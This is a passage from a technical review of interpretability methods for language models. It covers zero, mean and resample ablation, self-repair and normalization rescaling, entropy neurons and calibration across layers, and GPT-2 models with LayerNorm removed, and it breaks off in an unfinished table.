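Researchers mostly replace a component's output in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

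*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for neurons that help a model judge whether statements are true. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 5, carries no information about truth. Setting the neuron to zero puts it far below its value for the false statement, so the ablation pushes the model toward "false" on both statements. Mean ablation does better on average but can also overshoot. In the neurons they measured, it set activations up to 5.1 times as far from a pair's midpoint as the normal values were.

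How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most responsive to various grammatical rules and compared the resulting losses in accuracy. The losses under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

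### Self-repair

Ablating a component often changes the output less than its DLA suggests. The standard example is GPT-2 small's name task ("Mary" or "John"), in which three attention heads copy the correct name to the output and the correct name leads by 2.57 logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

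In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answering 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by resampling from 15 other prompts and measured every layer's DLA on the top token before and after. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit.

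McGrath and colleagues fix the RMSNorm scale at "the value attained in the forward pass", but an ablated run has its own forward pass, so it is unclear which scale they applied to it. If they used each run's own scale, an ablation that shortened the final state would increase the measured contributions of all later layers, and they would count some of that increase as compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined this possibility directly. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the head's own contribution:

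self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDLA

They call the second quantity a change in "direct effect", but they measure it at the original scale, so it is DLA. A head's output on an unrelated text usually has a DLA near zero, so resampling removes roughly the whole contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

They ablated individual heads in seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using ordinary text from The Pile, a training dataset, instead of a narrow task. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smallest GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others. They centered the logits so that an equal shift in every token's logit would not be counted as self-repair. Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its DLA was highest.

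Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some heads with large contributions, DLA had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. On some tokens, removing a head that had been supporting the correct token even raised that token's logit.

Some last-layer heads in Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no later attention head or MLP could compensate for their loss. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel from the same input, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head.

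### The rescaling formula

The algebra for a last-layer head is short. Let h be the final state, S its normalization scale, and z = w · h / S the token's logit without the constant b. The ablation changes the head's output by Δc, which changes the state to h + Δc and the scale to S′. The new logit is

z′ = w · (h + Δc) / S′ = (S/S′) · (z + ΔDLA)

where ΔDLA = w · Δc / S is the change in the head's contribution at the old scale. Subtracting z gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

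Δz = (S/S′ − 1) · z + (S/S′) · ΔDLA

The second term is the expected loss, slightly rescaled. The first term multiplies the entire logit, including everything that other components contributed. If the ablation shortens the final state, S/S′ is greater than 1, so the first term raises a positive logit.

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The table also shows the token's lead over a rival token that has a logit of 13 and no contribution from the head.

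| Quantity | Before | Rescaling of what was there | Loss of the head | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single logit | 15 | +0.30 | −0.51 | −0.21 |
| Lead over the rival | 2 | +0.04 | −0.51 | −0.47 |

The single logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.50. By the definition above, 0.29 of the loss, or 58%, counts as repaired, although no component behaved differently. If the head had contributed less than about 0.29, removing it would have raised the logit, and the head would have looked harmful. The rescaling has almost no effect on the lead, because it multiplies 2 instead of 15.

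Centering the logits does not help, because it only removes a constant added to every logit, and this effect multiplies them. Rushing and Nanda calculate that for two tokens 10 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2 logits. This is sizable, given that they consider a head's contribution significant at about 1 logit or more.

The smaller drop is real in the sense that the model does output that logit, but it would be wrong to conclude that another component took over the head's work. The first term in the formula and the parallel-component error in DLA both arise because a vector pointing along the final state changes the state's length.

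### How often ablation shortens the final state

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Of a million tokens, they kept the 2% on which the head's DLA was highest, or about 20,000. The ratio exceeded 1 on

- 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation,
- 98.75% with mean ablation, and
- 100% with zero ablation.

They suggest that a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, particularly on tokens where the head strongly supports the right answer, since other components probably support that answer too. Removing the output then shortens the residual stream vector, and replacing it with one from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length.

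These percentages come from a head chosen because it shows the effect well, and from tokens that favor it. In a second last-layer head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened the final state by around 5% even when tokens were not selected, which would add about 0.79 to a logit of 15. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of one last-layer head changed the scale much more than the other two ablations did, while for another head all three changed it by similar amounts.

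### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda claim in their abstract that normalization accounts for a nontrivial share of self-repair, "possibly 30%". To estimate this share, they added up the changes in DLA of all heads and MLPs after the ablated head and subtracted the sum from the total self-repair. They attributed the remainder to the normalization scale, then divided it by the ablated head's original DLA on each token, clipped the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged over the top 2% of tokens. In most models, the averages for many layers were around 30%.

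The percentage is a share of the head's contribution, and it equals the share of self-repair only if self-repair is complete. If self-repair offsets 60% of a head's DLA and normalization alone offsets 30%, normalization accounts for half of the repair. The paper uses the percentage in both senses.

The capping matters more because it can turn an average of zero into a positive one. Suppose the normalization effect is +60% of the head's DLA on half of the tokens and −60% on the other half. The true average is zero, but capping turns every −60% into 0, so the reported average is 30%. The ratios above make such an even split unlikely, at least for the head they measured, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is not. Rushing and Nanda add that the figure might instead mean that the normalization effect is larger than the head's whole contribution in 30% of cases. They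 recommend treating 30% as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate. Without the capping and the selection of tokens, the averages were too extreme to interpret.

### Repair by later components

The rest of self-repair comes from later components whose outputs change. Rushing and Nanda call one such mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads that output and subtracts 0.7x. When the early component is removed, the later one no longer subtracts 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

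They traced much of this to a small number of neurons. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's DLA in over 40% of the selected cases. However, the compensating neurons differ from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

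Both mechanisms can act on the same ablation. If a later neuron's contribution in the earlier example rose from −0.3 to −0.1 when the head was ablated, the logit would fall from 15 to 14.7 at the old scale. Multiplying by 1.02 brings it back to 14.99, so the loss of the head would appear to be almost perfectly repaired. The neuron supplied 0.20 of the 0.49 logits of repair, and the change of scale supplied the other 0.29.

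To isolate the effect of scale, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head while holding all later components at their original outputs. They did this once with the normalization free to change and once with it frozen. The difference between the two runs is the part of the ablation's effect that is due to scale.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether rescaling could explain the compensation they saw. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more ablating each one matters after the three name-copying heads are removed. Their ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. To rule out a general effect of disturbing the model, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40. Freezing the normalization made the backups stand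 out more clearly, so rescaling does not explain the backups in this circuit and, if anything, partly hides them.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and dispute that compensation is a reaction at all. They located one or two neurons that carry more than half of each model's true-or-false verdict, varied those neurons' activations in steps, and measured what other components contributed to the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the disturbance, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Most had already contributed against the verdict in the undisturbed model, so weakening the central neurons reduced this existing opposition. This is the same idea as anti-erasure, with evidence that the response is gradual rather than triggered by a failure. The evidence comes from a single task and from components selected because they promote or suppress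 words such as "true" and "wrong".

They also recorded the normalization scale on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. S/S′ ranged from 0.89 to 1.16, depending on the model and the strength of the intervention. For the three neurons they examined in detail, rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and for at most 0.6% when they swapped in the central neurons' activations from the opposite statement. Several neurons switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling cannot cause because it only multiplies contributions by a positive number.

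This is consistent with the 30% estimate because the two figures measure different things. In Ahmad and colleagues' setup, the scale multiplies one neuron's contribution to a difference between answers, whereas in Rushing and Nanda's it multiplies the whole logit of a single token, which is far larger. The interventions also differ. Deletion usually shortens the final state, but swapping in the opposite activation need not, because it replaces the old vector with a new one. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not apply to deletions, for which they would still freeze the scale.

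### A case where attribution and intervention agree

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 Small, an attention head's DLA differs from its direct effect by roughly 50% on average. Conclusions drawn from direct readouts can still hold under intervention. The clearest example is the year-range experiment in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, where the neurons' direct effects differed from the lens readouts only in magnitude.

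The researchers measured these effects by path patching, which replaces a component's output along one chosen path and leaves the other paths unchanged. For each neuron in MLP 10, they substituted its activation on the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. They held the outputs of later layers fixed but let the model recompute its final normalization.

The magnitudes had to differ because this version of the lens multiplies outputs by the unembedding without dividing by the scale. Stronger evidence is that patching the top ten neurons together had the same effect as the sum of ten separate patches. If the neurons had interacted much through the normalization, the sum would have been wrong, as it was for the two components whose direct effects added up to twice the actual lead.

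However, the conditions favored a match. Ten neurons out of 3,072 contribute little to the final state, and the replacement activations came from nearly identical sentences, so the scale can hardly have changed. The researchers also compared plots of the two sets of results by eye, so the match is weak evidence of how strongly each neuron promotes a year.

Path patching also found an indirect contribution that the direct readout missed. The logit lens showed no sign that MLP 8 computes "greater than", and replacing the layer's direct contribution to the logits lowered the model's performance by only 14%. Replacing its contributions through later MLPs lowered performance by 39%. For MLP 10, the corresponding figures were 56% and 16%. Ranking the layers by DLA alone would therefore underrate MLP 8, and rescaling would not correct this.

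### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote, which they called memory management. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked how much of an output b remained in a later state a with the projection ratio

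PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing of it is left along its own direction.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to the early head's output, and in the median case they removed 90.7% of it. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from these six heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the early head's output rather than opposing it by coincidence.

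DLA counts what the early head writes and what the erasing heads remove as two separate contributions. For the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 texts, the early head's contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads canceled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect.

The early head's output happens to align with the unembedding vector of " bottom", among other tokens, so the researchers constructed prompts to exploit this. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts " bottom", and according to DLA, the early head raises the logit of " bottom" relative to " top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its DLA stayed the same. Four other heads with high DLA lost much of theirs under the same treatment, as expected of heads that use the prompt. The early head was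 adding a nearly constant vector regardless of the prompt.

This second test alone doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the head doesn't contribute directly to these predictions. A constant push toward " bottom" would still raise that token's logit if nothing removed it, and the test tracked the head's DLA rather than the model's actual output. The conclusion therefore also depends on the erasure measurements. The evidence comes from a single head in a very small model, and the researchers do not claim that the pattern is general.

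The norm does not cause this error. Suppose an early head adds 2.0 to a logit difference and later heads respond by adding −1.8. Any shared scale multiplies both numbers equally, so the early head still appears to contribute most to the answer. Subtracting its output from the final state and recomputing the normalization doesn't correct the error, because the −1.8 remains. Ablating the head during the forward pass corrects it by also removing the later heads' response. The logit difference then falls by 0.2, apart from the effect of rescaling.

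### Corrections and new distortions

Ablation thus measures a component's net effect better than DLA does when later layers erase the component's output or when it works mainly through those layers. If backups exist, ablation is worse at showing what the component did in the original run. For example, DLA shows that the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small write the answer, even though the model loses little without them.

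Rescaling also distorts ablation results. The distortion is largest for single logits that are already high, for zero ablation, and for components whose output lies along the final state. Rushing and Nanda think it is mostly not a problem when searching for circuits, the small sets of components behind a behavior. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an underestimate seldom changes which ones an analyst includes, though it can in borderline cases. They advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalization during the intervention.

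Freezing the normalization scale makes ablation a weaker test of DLA. In a Pythia model, only the final normalization lies between a last-layer head and the logits. With the scale frozen, the formula reduces to Δz = ΔDLA, so the ablation agrees with the attribution regardless of what the head does. An ablation can reveal an error in that head's attribution only if the scale is free to change.

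## Calibration studies and neurons that set confidence through the norm

An ablation that freezes the normalization scale can't detect a component whose whole effect passes through that scale. Trained models contain such components, including entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons make a model less confident while adding almost nothing to any token's logit.

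### Finding entropy neurons

Each neuron in the last MLP layer writes one fixed vector, w_out, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Stolfo and colleagues took the cosine between w_out and each token's unembedding vector u_t, and computed the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary:

LogitVar(w_out) = Var over t of (u_t · w_out) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w_out‖)

A neuron that promotes a few particular words has a high variance in its effects across tokens. A neuron with very low variance pushes all tokens about equally, which barely changes the softmax probabilities. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons combined very low variance with unusually long output vectors. This is odd because training penalizes large weights and should have shrunk a long vector that did nothing. Earlier researchers had called these same neurons "entropy neurons" because increasing their activations changed the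 entropy of the output more than increasing those of other neurons.

The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix, W_U. Its singular value decomposition splits GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which W_U stretches each one. In descending order, these factors drop sharply to almost zero near index 755, which leaves about a dozen directions that hardly affect any logit. The architecture doesn't require this, since W_U maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 and could use all 768. The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected write almost exclusively into these dozen or so directions, the unembedding null space.

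Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, may be one cause of the null space. In two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the version trained with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages redundant encoding, but they tested only this pair.

### Why DLA gives them almost no credit

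The mechanism appears in the two-token model with a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores. Suppose the other components have written (4, 3, 0) and the neuron adds (0, 0, 12), so the final state is (4, 3, 12) and its scale is 7.51. The neuron's DLA is zero for both tokens because their vectors, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), are perpendicular to its output. Its DLA for the logit difference is therefore also zero. The table gives the loss, the negative log-probability of the right token, with and without the neuron.

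| Condition | Scale | A's lead | p(A) | Loss if A is right | Loss if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 7.51 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Neuron removed, scale frozen | 7.51 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Neuron removed, scale recomputed | 2.89 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.34 |

Removing the neuron changes the loss by 0.21 or 0.43, depending on which answer is correct, but only if the scale can change. The DLA terms still add up to the full model's logits, but the neuron makes every other component's term 2.6 times smaller. The drop in confidence therefore appears as weaker contributions from components whose outputs did not change.

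Stolfo and colleagues ran the same comparison on GPT-2 Small with 25,600 tokens of web text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the mean absolute change in loss, first with the LayerNorm denominator free to change (the total effect) and then with it fixed (the direct effect). Their direct effect excludes the rescaling, whereas the direct effect of removal used to test DLA includes it. The effects with and without rescaling did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the effect without rescaling was only a small fraction of the total.

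This test replaces the neuron's value with its average, so it measures only how the neuron varies from token to token. If a neuron always wrote the same long vector into the null space, it would raise the temperature everywhere, but the test would measure its effect as zero.

One minus the ratio of the fixed-scale effect to the total effect estimates the share that passes through the normalization. The two routes can partly cancel, and the fixed-scale effect may then exceed the total and make the estimate negative, so it is not a true percentage. Every model tested had last-layer neurons that wrote mostly into the null space, but the share for the strongest entropy neurons was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B and 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The difference matters for DLA because more than half of these neurons' effect in Pythia and Gemma reaches the logits directly.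 Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings explain the difference, but they did not isolate the cause.

### What the neurons do to predictions

The strongest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 of the last layer, which lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on some it had confidently got wrong. In one text about skin treatments, the model expected "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss from the wrong prediction.

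Repeated text strongly activates neuron 2378. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, so that it could predict the second half by copying. Capping the neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, the reduction was at most 20%. Disabling one attention head that detects repetition lowered the neuron's activation considerably, which shows that earlier parts of the network control it. In a lens or DLA study of copying in this model, the scale would therefore change systematically with copying.

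The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which also regulate confidence, but in a different way. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble the overall token frequencies, so moving toward or away from those frequencies changes its confidence. To identify these neurons in Pythia 410M, the researchers ablated each neuron and then restored the part of the logits along the log-frequency direction. For the neurons they selected, this removed much of the ablation's effect.

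A frequency neuron adds a vector to the logits, whereas an entropy neuron multiplies them. The addition can change which token ranks first, and DLA detects it. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, surprisingly, moves the output closer to the frequency distribution by suppressing common tokens. Apparently, the model would otherwise predict them more often than they occur. An analyst who compares two equally common tokens would see no contribution from such a neuron, even though it affects the entropy.

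### Copying from context

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying when the context contradicts what a model has learned. A typical prompt was "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with averages and recorded whether the answer came from the context, from the model's memory or from neither. Of the answers that had matched neither, 2.5% switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. Of the answers from memory, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

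In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of more answers than about 99% of random ablations did. For Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 91% and 92.5%. So the neurons affect copying, but even in Llama-3-8B the shift toward the context was only 6.2%.

The change of scale cannot explain these switches in Llama-3-8B. The model uses RMSNorm without a bias, so changing the final scale multiplies all the logits by the same positive number and leaves the top token unchanged. Tighidet and colleagues always took the top token as the answer, so the ablated neurons must have switched answers through their direct contributions to the logits. This conclusion comes from the algebra, not from their measurements. It is weaker for the models with LayerNorm, where a change of scale also changes the relative weight of the bias b.

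### Overconfidence after post-training

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, tends to make models overconfident. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether entropy neurons are responsible. They took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors in base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models, then selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar in each. The selections from the base and post-trained versions overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar weights in both. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

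The evidence doesn't establish that. A neuron with unchanged weights can still fire more or less often after post-training, because its input comes from layers that did change. The selection rule may also have missed some relevant neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than its other neurons, so they did not select by length. Recording the activations and the normalization scale in both versions would test this more directly.

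Changing the temperature can correct much of the overconfidence, whatever its source. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing all its output logits by one temperature, fitted on labeled questions, reduced this to 1.5%. The paper's own method, which fits the temperature without labels by comparing the model with its base version, reduced it to 2.9%. These errors were all measured on the model's actual output, without a lens.

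Luo and colleagues also use the logit lens to locate where post-training changes the computation. On questions where the two versions give different answers, their lens distributions over the answer letters are nearly identical in early layers, then diverge sharply. The divergence is real because the answers differ, but the early agreement is harder to interpret, since two nearly flat distributions are close to each other even if they favor different letters. The lens formula in the paper omits normalization, so the length of the states also affects how flat the distributions are. If the code omits it too, the layer where the versions appear to separate depends partly on when their states become long enough to give sharp distributions.

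### Calibration layer by layer

Three other studies compute calibration error at every layer, using an unfitted lens to read confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* applied the same approach to fake news. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared languages.

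| Study | Normalization before the unembedding | Answer that decides correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Final LayerNorm at every layer | The layer's own |
| Fake-news study | Final normalization at every layer | The layer's own |
| Zhou and colleagues | None in the formula | The final layer's |

Joshi and colleagues describe the pattern most fully for Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model. Accuracy on MMLU stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22, then rose and levelled off at about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell through the last layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed similar trends. Joshi and colleagues call the final decline in ECE a "confidence correction phase" and say the model actively adjusts its confidence after its answer has stabilized.

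A change in the lens's effective temperature could produce the same curve. Suppose the leading option on every question is 1.5 logits ahead of three equal rivals. Its probability is then 0.60, and if 60% of the answers are right, calibration is perfect. If the lens makes all logits 1.9 times as large at layer 28, the lead becomes 2.85, the probability becomes 0.85 and the ECE rises to 0.25. If the logits return to their original scale by the last layer, the ECE returns to zero. The answers and the relative support for the options stay the same throughout.

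Such a change has two possible explanations. The last layers may lower the model's confidence by writing into the unembedding null space, as entropy neurons do. That would be a correction in Joshi and colleagues' sense, although it works through scale. Or the states at layer 28 may still be in a form from which the unembedding produces overly sharp predictions, in which case the excess confidence is an artifact of the lens and the later layers have nothing to correct. The lens curve is consistent with both explanations, but it does show that a system that stopped at layer 28 and applied the unembedding there would be overconfident. Fitting one temperature per layer would show how much of the hump comes from a scale common to all questions.

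To test the role of the null space, Joshi and colleagues removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration error fluctuated slightly in both directions. They infer that the null space plays a supporting role. But entropy neurons act through the normalization, which divides by the full length of the state before the unembedding is applied, so truncating the unembedding leaves their effect intact. In the two-token example, the unembedding already gives the third coordinate no weight, so p(A) stays at 0.60 after truncation. Testing this route would require deleting the null-space part of the state before the normalization. The small fluctuations are therefore weak evidence about whether the null space sets the model's confidence.

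### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues' other intervention acts on the residual stream itself. They took the change in Phi-2's stream across each of the last three layers, scaled each change to length 1 and averaged them:

ĉ = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3, where c_i = (h_i − h_{i−1}) / ‖h_i − h_{i−1}‖

Adding a multiple of ĉ to the stream lowered both ECE and the largest calibration error in any single bin without reducing accuracy. The paper plots the improvement but gives no numbers for it. A direction computed on humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It did not work on Mistral or Llama-2.

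This result shows that the late updates are related to confidence. It also counts against an explanation based on the null space alone, since ĉ is spread over the full range of the unembedding's directions. But a vector that lowers confidence without changing the answers has the same effect as a higher temperature, so the experiment does not separate scale from content.

The length of the added vector would help show whether it acts through the final scale or directly through the logits. If a vector is perpendicular to the final state and the unembedding ignores it, it must be 46% as long as the state to act like a temperature of only 1.1. A much shorter vector would have to work through the logits, for example by raising tokens other than the leading answer. Repeating the intervention with the final scale frozen would settle the question for vectors added to the last layer's state. Joshi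 and colleagues fairly say that the result "weakly" suggests a calibration subspace.

### Fake news and a correction that may not have failed

The fake-news study found the same rise and fall in calibration error in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. It mainly examined the effect of rewriting the articles, giving fake stories the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones the style of a tabloid. Averaged over four of these attacks, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 31–41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

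A change in temperature could not have caused the loss of accuracy. The final ECE values show that the models were confidently wrong, and objections to the lens don't apply to them because they come from the models' real output.

The study's results suggest that the late-layer correction survives rewriting in two of the models, although the study claims that rewriting breaks it. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. For LLaMA-3-8B on the LUN dataset, average accuracy under attack was 0.49 and average ECE was 0.34, so average confidence at the last layer was at most 0.82. For Mistral-7B, the limit is 0.81. The study reports that confidence stayed near 0.95 through the upper layers, so the last layers must still have lowered it. For LLaMA, confidence even ended lower than on the original articles, where it was at least 0.85. ECE rose mainly because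 accuracy collapsed and the last layers lowered confidence far too little to match.

The style of the rewrite also affected calibration. Sensational and emotional versions raised the final ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral ones changed it by −0.03 to +0.10. These are also final-layer values, so the difference does not depend on the lens, but it may depend on GPT-3.5, which wrote all of these versions.

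### Better calibration before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues report the opposite pattern for most languages other than English. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 4.6% on exam questions in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages. Calibration in English improved through the last layer, but in most of the other languages it was best a few layers earlier. They attribute this to training having specialized the last layer for English.

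Zhou and colleagues use the final layer's answer at every depth and measure how much probability each layer gives it. Accuracy is therefore the same at every layer, and ECE changes only with confidence. This makes it especially easy to mistake a change in temperature for an improvement. On Bengali math problems, the model was right 18% of the time, and its ECE was 66% at the last layer but 1.6% at layer 23. Confidence here was the average gap in probability between the top two tokens, which must have been about 84% at the last layer. In early layers with flat distributions, this gap is close to zero, so it probably passes through 18% somewhere in between. A layer that gave every answer a confidence of 18% would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

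The missing normalization may also make the last layer incomparable with the others. When a Llama model returns its hidden states through Hugging Face's Transformers library, the last one has already passed through the final normalization, but the others have not. Code that applied the paper's formula to these states would therefore use a normalized state only at the last layer, where the paper reports the deterioration. It is unclear whether the paper's code did this.

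Some of the ECE values should also be treated with caution. The paper reports an ECE of 41.9% for Llama in Chinese. ECE cannot exceed the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and that difference is 36% based on the confidences in another of the paper's tables. The two tables therefore cannot both use the same standard definitions.

The paper also fits a single temperature to the final layer, which partly tests the temperature explanation. The table compares the results on the multilingual exam questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means no discrimination.

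| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Final layer with one fitted temperature | 23.4% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 68.3% |
| Best-calibrated earlier layer | 14.3% | 71.4% | 17.6% | 66.7% |

Aya, a multilingual model, is overconfident in every language. Applying a single temperature at the final layer improved its ECE more than moving to an earlier layer did, and the earlier layer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. Scale alone could explain these figures.

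In Llama, by contrast, a single temperature did not help, perhaps because its languages need different corrections, and the earlier layer separated right from wrong answers better. A fixed temperature left AUROC unchanged, so it cannot explain this gain. In the 70B version, averaging several layers chosen separately for each language raised AUROC from 65% to 79%. Earlier layers may therefore hold information about which answers are right, for instance because they give less probability to a final answer that becomes likely only in the last layers. But a scale that varies from question to question could also change AUROC, and in an unnormalized lens, the length of each state is such a scale.

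## Experiments on models with normalization removed

If DLA differs from the direct effect because of the final normalization, the two should agree in a model without normalization. Baroni, Khara and colleagues built such a model from each of the four GPT-2 sizes in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2026). An earlier version, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reported the 50% gap between DLA and the direct effect.

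### Dividing by a constant

The method replaces the scale σ(x) in each LayerNorm, which differs from token to token, with a constant σ̄, the average of σ over many tokens:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ(x)) / σ̄ + β

The idea comes from *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024), which covers only GPT-2 Small. When all 25 LayerNorms were replaced at once, the model's loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20 nats, much worse than a uniform guess. Heimersheim therefore replaced them gradually while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The loss jumped at many of the replacements, and further training brought it back down.

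Heimersheim removed the normalizations before the MLPs first, then those before the attention layers, and then the final normalization. Each attention layer uses its normalized input to determine where its heads attend and to supply what they copy, and training was more stable when the normalization for the first use was replaced before that for the second. First tokens and end-of-text markers, which have much larger norms, had a separate constant until late in the process.

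In GPT-2 Large and XL, this procedure made the gradients explode, so Baroni and colleagues changed it in two ways. They kept a running average of σ during training, so that each constant fitted the model's current states. They also added an auxiliary loss at the final normalization:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ_t − σ̂)²

Here σ_t is the normalization scale at position t, σ̂ is the average scale over ordinary tokens, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes all positions toward the same scale, which makes a constant a better substitute for the computed scale. In GPT-2 Small, the replacements ran from step 20 to step 104, and fine-tuning continued to step 300, at about half a million tokens per step. For each model size, the researchers also fine-tuned a control model that kept its normalization.

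### What removal costs

The table gives the loss in nats on OpenWebText and on a filtered version of The Pile. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) lists these values beside results from its own removal method.

| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, removed | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, removed |
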